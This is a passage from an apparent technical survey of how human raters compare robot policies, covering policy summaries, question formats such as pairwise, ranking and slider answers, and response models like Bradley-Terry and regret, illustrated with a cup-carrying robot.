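If a second policy crashes in only 0.1% of its runs, the chance of seeing no crash from either is still about 80%, so most raters could not tell that one policy is ten times as dangerous as the other. A rater would have to watch about 300 runs of the first policy to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, which would take an hour if each run lasts 12 seconds. If the 20 clips are random 1.5-second pieces of 12-second runs and a crash takes an instant, the chance of seeing no crash from the first policy rises to about 98%.

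A weighted set avoids the problem as long as someone has listed crashes as an objective. The set's weighted average must then be exactly 0.01 crashes per run, so it must include crashes with a total weight of 1%. If crashes are not listed, the set may leave them out, just as a random sample may.

The rater then has to interpret the figure "1%", which people may not do well. According to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people give small stated probabilities too much weight. When people learn about a rare event only by watching samples, they often give it too little weight, partly because many samples don't contain it. A rater might therefore reject the better policy after seeing a vivid crash marked "1%", or choose the worse one after seeing 20 clips without a crash. The second error seems worse for a robot that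 can hurt someone, because the rater never learns of the risk.

### Summaries of chosen moments

Instead of sampling at random, a program can pick out the moments that matter most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm of that name which works like an editor making a football highlights reel. It runs the policy many times in a simulator and gives each state s an importance score:

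I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. Importance is high when a wrong move would greatly reduce that reward. Crossing an empty floor scores low because a small detour hardly matters, while squeezing past a chair with a full cup scores high. In the experiments, the algorithm kept five important moments, each with 40 steps of context, from 50 simulated games.

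The experiments used three agents trained to play a version of Pacman for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and picked one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with highlights.

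Highlights had a larger advantage over the opening moments of a game, with odds 12 times as high. A busy person who watched until they ran out of time would see these opening moments, which were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to compare. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some participants expected it to get caught.

A second study, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage of highlights over random clips. It also tested a version of the algorithm that avoids showing similar moments. This version helped with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart, but made no clear difference for the other pairs. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) compared the same version with random clips in another Pacman study, and later work cites it as further evidence that highlights are better.

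Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For the middle pair in the first study, people chose better with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out.

Highlights have two weaknesses when the aim is to find out what a person wants. First, the Q-values come from the reward that trained the agent, and people may not trust that reward. If the designer forgot to penalise noise, noise won't make a moment count as important. A badly trained agent may also fail to recognise dangerous moments. Second, a reel of critical moments doesn't show how often they occur. Some participants justified their choice by a single event, and Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give it too much or too little weight.

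### Showing where two policies disagree

A separate reel for each policy may be of little use if both policies do the same thing at the critical moments. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, look for the moments where the two policies part ways:

1. Run the first policy, and at every state check which action the second would take.
2. Where the actions differ, let the second policy continue on its own from that state for a few steps. Record both paths, then put the second policy back and carry on.
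3. Rank the disagreements by how far apart the two paths end up. The measure is the difference in value between the two final states, where a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates, put on a common scale.
4. Show the top five, with both policies on the screen together. Then swap the policies' roles and repeat.

This gives the rater a common start for every clip and picks revealing situations without a trusted score, but the ranking still relies on the agents' own estimates. A disagreement ranks high when both sets of estimates rate one policy's outcome as good and the other's as bad, so a difference that neither agent's training reward measured may never rank in the top five.

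In the first of two studies, 74 people judged which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The three agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw highlights. Some viewers of the highlights were put off the best agent because they thought it was indecisive, apparently because one of the five clips showed its frog hopping between logs.

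The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right moments. The disagreement group saw both agents side by side in the same situation, while the highlights group watched a separate video of each agent. The side-by-side layout alone may have helped.

The second study is closer to a choice between policies with different priorities. It asked 45 people which of two simulated cars gave more weight to things such as speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better for one pair of cars but not for the other. The one success owed a lot to chance, because the highlights of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ between methods in either study.

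A summary of a robot team's behaviour can also mislead if it shows each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which tested summaries of team behaviour on 20 people, warns against this. If two robots can each fetch the cup or clear the chair, the most likely sequence for both may start with the cup, even though they never both go for it on the same trip.

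### Descriptions in words and numbers

A written description can cover far more runs than a rater would watch. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), a language model summarized an agent's behavior from logs of 50 runs. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than a highlights video for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent out of three, the text gave no significant advantage for any of the agents tested. As with the Pacman and lava games, people's preferences did not match what helped them.

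Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent did things. This is a little worrying, since the language model worked from a record of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons it gave were interpretations. Six researchers checked its factual points against videos and scored their accuracy at 0.82 out of 1 on average, with half marks for partly correct points, though all the researchers who judged one of the agents rejected a statement that it frequently checked for walls.

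The most compact description is the value vector, such as "18 seconds, 5 millilitres". The rater doesn't need to watch anything and can't be misled by an unlucky sample. Participants in the transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues compared overall results in this way. But the rater can judge only what is in the vector, so a robot that moves jerkily or crowds people gets no penalty. An average can also describe an outcome that never happens, as with the varying policy, which loses 30 millilitres on average but never in a single run.

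No single form is likely to suit every rater and task. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people work out a policy from examples in different ways depending on the context. Sometimes they seem to assume the agent will repeat what it did in similar situations, and sometimes they seem to infer what it is trying to achieve. Choosing examples to match the method people were using could improve their predictions. For the cup robot, a rater who expects it to repeat its past actions needs to see many kinds of situation, while one who is guessing its priorities learns more from a few moments when speed and dryness conflict.

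## What the rater is asked to answer

After watching some behaviour, a rater can answer several kinds of question. The simplest is which of two runs is better. Richer questions tell the organisers more, but they take more time and attention, and some only work if raters use a scale consistently. This is what each format offers:

| Question | Runs to watch | What the answer conveys |
|---|---|---|
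| A or B? | 2 | The order of one pair |
| A, B or no difference? | 2 | The order of one pair, or that the two are close |
| Which of four is best? | 4 | The order of 3 of the 6 pairs |
| Which of four is best, and are the others good or poor? | 4 | The order of 5 pairs, if one of the others is good and two are poor |
| How do you rank all four? | 4 | The order of all 6 pairs |
| How much better is A than B? | 2 | The order of one pair and the size of the gap |
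| Which group of two is better? | 4 | The order of the two groups |

### One pair at a time

Raters are usually asked "A or B?" because the question needs almost no explanation, even though it has only two possible answers and so each answer carries at most one bit of information. *CRED* (2026), for instance, showed 25 people pairs of simulated robot paths and asked which path they preferred.

The number of answers understates the work raters do in this format. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out that a rater who makes 100 comparisons has to assess twice as many runs as one who gives 100 ratings. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences. On one task, a simulated runner called Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two videos were so similar.

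The time per answer also depends on what the rater has to watch. People answering questions about a robot's behaviour in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) took 27 seconds on average, more than five times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for short clips. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot with different settings for speed, distance and notifications. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the participants completed about 41 before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds, and found it exhausting. The same people filled in a questionnaire about the settings in about four minutes and gave feedback in their own words in about six. A good selection rule would skip most of the pairs, but it wouldn't make each answer quicker.

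### Allowing "no difference"

In some pairs, neither option is better. For example, a household that minds a spilled millilitre twice as much as a second of waiting has no preference between the fast and gentle policies. If the rater has to pick one, the choice is random but gets recorded as a preference. *PrefO2O* (2026) therefore lets people answer A, B or indifferent. Hwang and colleagues instead let people skip pairs they couldn't tell apart, which saves effort but loses the information that the two runs were close.

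If raters have a single "no difference" button, the organisers can't tell whether the runs looked the same, differed in ways that cancel out, or differed in a way the rater missed. If the runs looked the same, a longer clip might reveal a difference. If differences in speed and spillage cancel out, a longer clip won't help, and either policy will do.

### Picking the best of several

Bıyık's doctoral thesis on comparing robot behaviour, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), covers most of these formats, including choosing the best of several runs. That format suits policy selection well because the organisers mainly need a winner. Picking the best of four runs compares the winner with the other three after four viewings, whereas three separate comparisons would take six. The answer doesn't rank the losers, though, so if the winner later turns out to be unsafe, there is no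 runner-up.

In Bıyık's hierarchical version, the rater picks a run and then sees new options that start where that run ended. This helps when people's preferences depend on what has just happened. For example, someone who normally likes the fast policy may want the robot to slow down after it has spilled something.

### Rankings and the pairs inside them

A ranking of n runs gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. If a rater ranks the cup policies fast, steady, gentle, the organisers can infer that fast beats steady, steady beats gentle and fast beats gentle, but these aren't three independent answers.

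One reason is that the third pair can follow from the other two. Someone who answered three separate questions at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time, for example by preferring fast to steady, steady to gentle and gentle to fast. A ranking can't be circular, so counting the third pair as another vote makes the organisers overconfident. The problem grows with the length of the list. Ten runs yield 45 pairs, but a ranking of them carries no more information than about 22 yes-or-no answers, because there are only 3,628,800 possible orders.

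One mistake can also affect more than one pair. If the rater looked away when the robot spilled under the fast policy, the answers for both pairs that include that policy may be wrong. If the rater had watched fresh runs for each pair, one missed spill would have affected only one answer.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, prove results for comparing n trajectories at once, but they assume a separate noisy answer for every pair and leave rankings as an open problem. Zintgraf and colleagues use only the n − 1 neighbouring pairs, here fast over steady and steady over gentle. This removes the pairs that follow from others, but neighbouring pairs still share a run, so their outcomes are not independent. If all three policies were equally good and the rater misjudged each one slightly at random, the order fast, steady, gentle would come up one time in six, rather than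 the one in four expected from two independent comparisons.

The *Plackett–Luce model* avoids splitting the ranking into pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the runs and then the best of those left. With utilities u for the three policies, the probability of this ranking is

P = exp(u_fast) / [exp(u_fast) + exp(u_steady) + exp(u_gentle)] × exp(u_steady) / [exp(u_steady) + exp(u_gentle)]

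When the utilities are equal, this gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as it should.

### Does ranking beat pairwise comparison?

Zintgraf and colleagues tested several formats with a tool that introduces one new option per question. In the pairwise version, the user compares the new option with the current favourite. In the ranking version, the user adds it to an ordered list of everything seen so far. In the clustering version, the user picks a single best option and sorts the rest into groups. In the "top-rank" version, the user orders only the best few.

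The first experiments used simulated users with five objectives. Pairwise questions gave the worst results, especially when the answers were noisy. Ranking was generally best, though its lead over clustering and top-rank wasn't significant when noise was high. The paper attributes ranking's advantage to the better picture it gives of the user's whole utility function, which helps the tool suggest better options.

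This comparison favors ranking because it counts questions rather than effort. Every time a new option arrived, the simulated user reassessed the entire list with fresh random errors. A ranking question therefore collected far more judgments than a pairwise one, though each counted as one question.

Real people need more time to make that extra judgment. Zintgraf and colleagues gave 50 crowd workers one minute with each of three formats to find a good job offer, described by its salary, days at home and months of probation. The workers answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and reached similar utility with all three formats. Ranking's advantage per question therefore roughly disappeared under the time limit. The workers rated ranking as too much effort slightly more often, and more of them felt that the pairwise version captured their preferences.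 Even so, they most wanted ranking in a decision-making tool, and clustering was the least popular.

The workers answered on behalf of an imaginary person whose tastes the researchers had described, rather than giving their own preferences. This let the researchers score the results, but it also meant that the task was partly about following instructions.

The final test used a real decision about traffic control in Amsterdam. The team simulated rush hour under 256 settings and measured 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the city then used both versions of the tool until they were satisfied:

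| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when they ranked and different settings when they answered pairwise questions.

Two experts are too few to establish that ranking is more reliable. If only three of the settings had looked attractive to them, they would have agreed by luck a third of the time. Their different pairwise choices could be mistakes, or they could reflect a difference in priorities that ranking happened to hide. Nobody knew either expert's true utility, so there was no way to check. It's also unclear which format is faster, because each expert was quicker with whichever version came second.

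Another reason for caution with robots is that raters have to compare videos. A job offer is three numbers, so a user can check a new one against a list of eight at a glance. Eight videos are harder to keep in mind, and rewatching them would use up much of the time that ranking saves.

### How much better?

None of these formats records how strongly the rater prefers one run to the other, which is why the varying cup policy can win 70% of single-run comparisons despite having the worst average. Asking raters for the strength of their preference could fix this. With a penalty of one point per millilitre, a clean run of the varying policy beats a gentle run by 18 points, and a flood loses by 82. Averaged over many runs, the varying policy loses by 12 points.

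Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people answer with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer B) to 1 (strongly prefer A). They model an error-free answer as

slider = (u_A − u_B) / (αδ), cut off at −1 and 1

Here δ is the largest utility difference between any two runs for that person, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how large a difference must be before the person pushes the slider all the way. The model then adds random error. It has to learn αδ for each user, because people with identical preferences can use the slider differently.

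In the cup example, how a rater uses the slider can change which policy wins. Suppose one rater moves it to the end only for differences of 82 points or more. The clean runs get 0.22 and the floods get −1, for an average of about −0.15, so the gentle policy wins. Another rater has the same preferences but moves the slider to the end for differences of 18 points or more. The answers are now 1 and −1, the average is 0.4, and the varying policy wins. Fitting a separate scale for each person helps, but it can't recover everything, because the second rater's answers don't record how much worse a flood is than a small annoyance.

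Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in two studies, with 18 and 14 people, on a robot serving a drink. They compared it with a choice of A, B or "about equal". After ten questions, the slider data predicted people's later answers significantly better. But when participants saw the run the system picked for them, their ratings did not differ significantly between the formats. This second result matters more for choosing a policy. People also found the three-way choice slightly easier, and didn't find the slider more expressive.

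Zintgraf and colleagues rejected strength ratings. They argue that people's preferences are naturally an order, and that treating degrees of preference as exact ratios risks building a false assumption into the model. Other kinds of rating seem to pose a similar difficulty. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), crowd workers took longest per question when they could choose any number to rate each item, and many struggled to set a scale and remember how they had used it.

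A less demanding approach is to infer the strength of a preference from how quickly the rater answers, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times, and compares them within groups, such as one person's answers, because some people are slower than others. In tests with simulated response times, it performed as well as a standard method while using 61–83% as much data.

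Raters can also give a reason for each choice, as in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). A reason such as "it spilled" identifies which part of the run mattered, which a ranking or a slider cannot do.

### Comparing groups of runs

Hwang and colleagues set their navigation policy's weights on speed, safety and other objectives by asking people to compare groups of runs. Each group contains runs made under similar weights, so one group might be consistently careful and the other quick. When the rater picks a group, the method rules out the weights behind the other one.

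The paper reports that groups were 17.8% more effective than pairs. To measure this, people read a scenario, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child, and saw two runs, one from the weights inferred for that scenario and one from the weights inferred for a different scenario. The win rate is how often people picked the run meant for the scenario they read, so guessing would give 0.5.

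| Format | Answers | Runs shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.588 |

The 17.8% is a relative gain, from 0.552 to 0.650, or about 10 percentage points. With groups of two, raters had to give half as many answers but watch just as many runs.

The gain may not come from the grouping itself, because the pairwise baseline was weak. Pairs did barely better than guessing, and the weights inferred from 50 pairs were no closer to the experts' weights than those inferred from 10. The group method also rules out regions of weights before fitting, which the pairwise method does not do. ChatGPT reached 0.600 using a written description of each scenario and no comparisons.

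When a policy's runs vary, the choice also depends on how the rater compares groups. Hwang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that a group wins if its runs win a clear majority of the one-to-one pairings. Suppose a rater sees five runs of the varying cup policy and five of the gentle one. A rater who counts winning runs will choose the varying policy 84% of the time, because most of its runs are usually clean. A rater who adds up the total delay and spillage will choose it only 17% of the time, because a single flood outweighs four quick deliveries. Raters who are asked only "Which group is better?" could use either method.

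### What the wording changes

Even a rater comparing only two runs can be asked different questions about them, such as which they prefer, which did the task better, or which they would deploy.

Raters asked "Which do you prefer?" can judge by whatever standard they like. If one run delivers a cup quickly but spills some, and a gentler run delivers it full, a rater in a hurry may prefer the fast one. Asked "Which did the task better?", the same rater may choose the gentle run because the task was to deliver a full cup. If nobody has stated the task's standard, raters will supply their own, and the organisers may mistake different readings of the task for different tastes.

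"Which would you deploy?" is about the policy's future runs, including runs in other kitchens and around other people. A rater who has seen the varying policy make one quick, clean delivery might prefer it and think it did the task better, but still refuse to deploy it without knowing how often it floods the floor. This question is closest to the decision the organisers face, but it requires the rater to guess about behaviour they haven't seen. It therefore makes most sense after the rater has seen a fair set of runs or been told how often failures happen.

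Studies of behaviour use all of these kinds of question. *CRED* asked for a preference. Amitai and Amir asked which agent was better at Frogger, and Amir and Amir asked people to choose a Pacman agent to play on their behalf. Hwang and colleagues' raters and Zintgraf and colleagues' crowd workers judged on behalf of someone in a described situation. These judgments show whether raters can apply someone else's priorities, but give little evidence of which policy the raters would want at home.

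## How an answer becomes an estimate of what the rater wants

The organisers use a response model to estimate utility from raters' choices, such as picking the gentle run over the fast one. They look for the utilities under which the model makes the actual answers likely.

### Formulas for a noisy choice

Most projects use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the rater's utilities for the two options. The *rationality coefficient* β, a positive number, measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. If β is close to zero, the rater picks almost at random, and if it is very large, the rater almost never picks the worse option. With β = 1, the rater picks the better option 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 4.

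Only the difference in utility counts, so adding 10 to both utilities changes nothing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. The answers alone therefore reveal only β multiplied by the difference. To separate the two, the organisers have to fix a scale, for example by measuring utility in seconds of waiting.

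The *probit* model replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, write it as

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2 σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula can be read as describing a rater who perceives each utility with a random error of standard deviation σ and picks whichever seems higher. The two models give similar predictions for close pairs but differ on obvious ones. Suppose σ is set so that both give a 73% chance of picking the better option when the utilities differ by 1. When they differ by 5, mistakes occur about once in 150 answers under the Bradley-Terry model and about once in 1,000 under the probit model, so a single mistake on an easy pair distorts a probit estimate more.

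Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues added a similar allowance to their own models, but it did not help the models predict people's answers.

Neither formula has room for the answer "no difference". A threshold model adds it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B − τ)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_B − u_A − τ)))

P(no difference) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

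The threshold τ is the lead in utility that an option needs before the rater picks it half the time. With β = 1 and τ = 1, a rater who values two runs equally answers "no difference" 46% of the time and picks each run 27% of the time. When τ is zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Knox and colleagues use a simpler method that counts "same" as half a vote for each option. This draws the two utilities together but ignores that some raters say "same" much more readily than others.

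### Updating a belief

Suppose the organisers don't know whether a household minds spills more than waiting. Under one hypothesis, the gentle run's utility is 1 higher than the fast run's, and under the other it is 1 lower. Both start at 50%, and β = 1. The rater picks the gentle run, which has a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis is now

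(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If the rater picks the gentle run a second time, it becomes

(0.73 × 0.73) / (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27) = 0.88

Each answer for the gentle run multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each answer for the fast run divides them by the same number, so a third answer for the fast run would bring the belief back to 73%. The calculation treats the answers as independent. If the rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, the second adds very little information.

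It also depends on β being right. This is what the organisers would believe if the true value were 1 and they assumed something else:

| Assumed β | After one answer | After two agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 65% |
| 1 (true value) | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

After two agreeing answers, organisers who assume β = 3 expect to be wrong about once in 400 cases, but they are actually wrong about once in eight. In this example enough further answers would correct the error, because the rater favours the better run for any true β above zero, but the organisers may stop early because they think the matter is settled. If they assume too low a β, they keep asking questions whose answers they already have good reason to predict. Using one β for everybody is also risky, because it gives a careless rater's answers as much weight as a careful rater's.

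The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a difference in utility from raters' choices. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does this by collecting several raters' choices on the same pair and converting the share who choose A. With β = 1, a share of 73% means a difference of 1. If all five raters on a panel choose A, the formula gives an infinite difference, so estimates from small panels need some kind of cap. The method infers the strength of a preference from how much raters disagree, so it works only if they disagree in roughly the way the formula assumes.

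### Linear and Gaussian-process utility

An answer about two runs is more useful if it also gives information about other runs. The usual approach is to assume, as PASTEL does, that utility is a weighted sum of features, such as time and spill. Every answer then helps the organisers estimate the weights, which apply to every policy in the pool. With two features there is only one trade-off to learn, so a handful of good questions may be enough. But under this assumption, more of a feature is always better or always worse. Some people might find a fast robot unnerving and a slow one irritating, and a weighted sum of speed and spill can't represent that without another feature, such as the distance from an ideal speed.

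A *Gaussian process* makes a weaker assumption, which is that runs with similar features have similar utilities. It is a probability distribution over whole utility functions, and it needs no weights. Bıyık and colleagues base it on a measure of similarity between two runs with feature lists x and x′:

similarity = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²)

The similarity shrinks as the runs get further apart, and θ determines how quickly. An answer shifts the estimates for the two runs on screen and for runs close to them, while the estimates for distant runs stay uncertain. The model can therefore represent a utility that peaks at a medium speed, but the organisers need answers from every region that matters. As Bıyık notes, some earlier Gaussian-process methods predicted the outcome of each comparison directly, which doubles the number of inputs and gives no utility for a single run.

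Bıyık and colleagues compared a linear model of the rater's utility with a Gaussian process in simulations of a car and a throwing robot. When the simulated rater's utility was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the utility was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's accuracy varied a lot from run to run.

They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave scores to eight targets, and the robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 comparisons per method, people rated the shot that each method considered best:

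| Method | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear utility, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The task suited the Gaussian process, because a linear utility is always highest near the extremes of speed and angle, and several targets were in the middle. A linear model with the distance to each target as a feature would have had a much better chance. The accuracy figures are also rough, since each person answered only five test questions. In the two lower rows, both methods predicted 62% of answers correctly, yet the linear one picked a worse shot on average. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to represent the best option, which is the failure that matters most when choosing a policy.

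A Gaussian process doesn't solve the problem of having many features, because the computation gets heavy. Bıyık and colleagues assume there are only a few.

### What a preference over clips measures

So far, u has been the utility of whatever the rater saw. If the rater saw a whole run, the obvious choice for u is the run's return. A clip is harder to interpret, because the rater may or may not consider what would have happened next.

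Most work assumes that the rater does not. On this view, the utility of a clip is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. (This is different from simple regret, which measures the cost of picking the wrong policy at the end.) Let V*(s) be the highest expected return anyone could get from state s onwards. If every action has a certain outcome, then

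regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The response model is the Bradley-Terry formula with minus the regret as the utility.

Suppose the cup robot is 10 seconds from the table and loses one point for every second. In one two-second clip it walks towards the table and ends 8 seconds away. In another it walks in the wrong direction and ends 12 seconds away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a coin toss. The regrets are

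towards the table: −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0

away from the table: −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4

With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip that ends near the table, which seems much more realistic.

The models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe two clips, one that shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

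The disagreement disappears when both runs are complete, begin from the same start and involve no chance. V*(start) is then the same for both runs and nothing remains to be earned at the end, so the run with the higher return also has the lower regret. Organisers who are able to show complete runs can avoid much of this problem.

Chance brings it back. The general definition adds up the shortfall of each decision:

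regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. Because it averages over possible outcomes, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision by this measure even if the ticket wins.

If a household minds a spilled millilitre as much as a second's wait, a clean run of the varying policy is worth −12 and a gentle run −30, so a rater who judges outcomes prefers the clean run. But the varying policy is worth −42 on average, 12 points worse than the gentle one. A rater who treats the choice between the two policies as a single decision, and judges that decision, prefers the gentle policy whatever happened in the runs shown. That would stop the varying policy from winning most single-run comparisons, but only if the rater already knows how often it floods.

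In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to answer according to a chosen model. They also distinguish a third possibility, *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus V*(end), minus V*(start). When outcomes are certain, it equals the negative of the regret. When they aren't, it also rises with good luck and falls with bad luck.

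### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues call a response model *identifiable* if unlimited answers about every possible pair of equally long clips would reveal a reward with the same optimal policies as the rater's own. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the clips that never lose a comparison show which actions are optimal in each state.

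The partial-return model can fail this test in several ways, one of which involves gambles. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The risky action is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers are the same in both cases even though the right policy differs. Shao and colleagues' example of the erratic and mediocre policies has the same structure. In both examples, the rater's mistakes could reveal the difference, but Knox and colleagues consider relying on them an undesirable crutch.

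Another failure occurs in tasks that can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same, but the best policy may change. A robot that loses a point per step until it reaches its goal should get there quickly, but if the constant turns that loss into a gain of one point per step, it should never arrive. Single-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor, which helps determine which policy is best.

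A simulation shows how large the effect of gambles can be. On ten random grid maps, a robot could go to a safe square worth 50 points or to a risky one where it gained 1,000 or lost 50 with equal probability. With 3,000 simulated comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy on all ten maps and the partial-return model on none. Each model learned from answers generated by its own formula, so the result shows that raters who followed the regret model would be more informative, but it isn't evidence that people follow it.

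### How well the models predicted people

To find that out, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned about a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants based on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

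They scored each model by its average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the person's actual answer. A lower loss is better, and converting it back gives a typical probability:

| Response model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted start, clip and end | 0.548 | 58% |

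The regret model does modestly better, but neither model comes close to predicting every answer. The last row best describes how people judged. Relative to the reward inside the clip, they gave the value of the end state a weight of 0.94, where the regret model uses 1 and the partial-return model uses 0. They gave the start state a weight of 0.53, about half of what the regret model uses. So people cared a lot about where the van ended up but only partly allowed for where it had started.

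The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap in the table would probably be different for random clips. They filtered out nearly two-thirds of the participants, which favours any model that assumes competent raters. They also taught participants what to value, so the study tested how people apply a known reward, not how they express their own tastes. The outcomes of the van's moves were always certain, so regret and change in expected return were the same. The data therefore can't show whether people forgive bad luck, which one would need to know for the varying cup policy.

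The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and computed the best policy for each. Both models led to near-optimal policies with a few hundred answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90. When they tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The constant-per-step problem was serious in practice. The full dataset included some clips in which the task ended early, and the researchers set the reward after the end to zero, which determines the constant. Without those clips, the partial-return model's policy scored −12.7 and the regret model's policy scored 0.999, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal.

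### Objections to the regret model

The regret model needs V*, the value of optimal behaviour, and both the organisers and the rater may have trouble supplying it.

The regret model requires the organisers to re-estimate V* every time they adjust their guess at the reward, because the optimal behaviour changes with it. Knox and colleagues worked out 70 policies in advance and, for each guess, used the best of them as an approximation. This is slower than adding up rewards, and it gets harder in complex tasks. *Contrastive preference learning*, summarised in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), avoids this step. It keeps the regret model but fits a policy directly to the answers, without a separate reward. This is convenient for training a policy, but less so for organisers who want to compare policies they already have.

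Assmus and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that raters may not know the optimal policy, in which case they can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. Their alternative scores a clip by its rewards plus a rough forecast of how the policy shown will continue. Suppose a robot carries the cup to within a step of the table and then hesitates for 20 seconds in every run. A clip that stops just before the hesitation has no regret, because a perfect robot would finish from there in a second, but a rater who has seen this robot before expects it to stall. The forecast about the actual robot is more useful for choosing a policy, though the rater needs to have watched the robot enough to make it.

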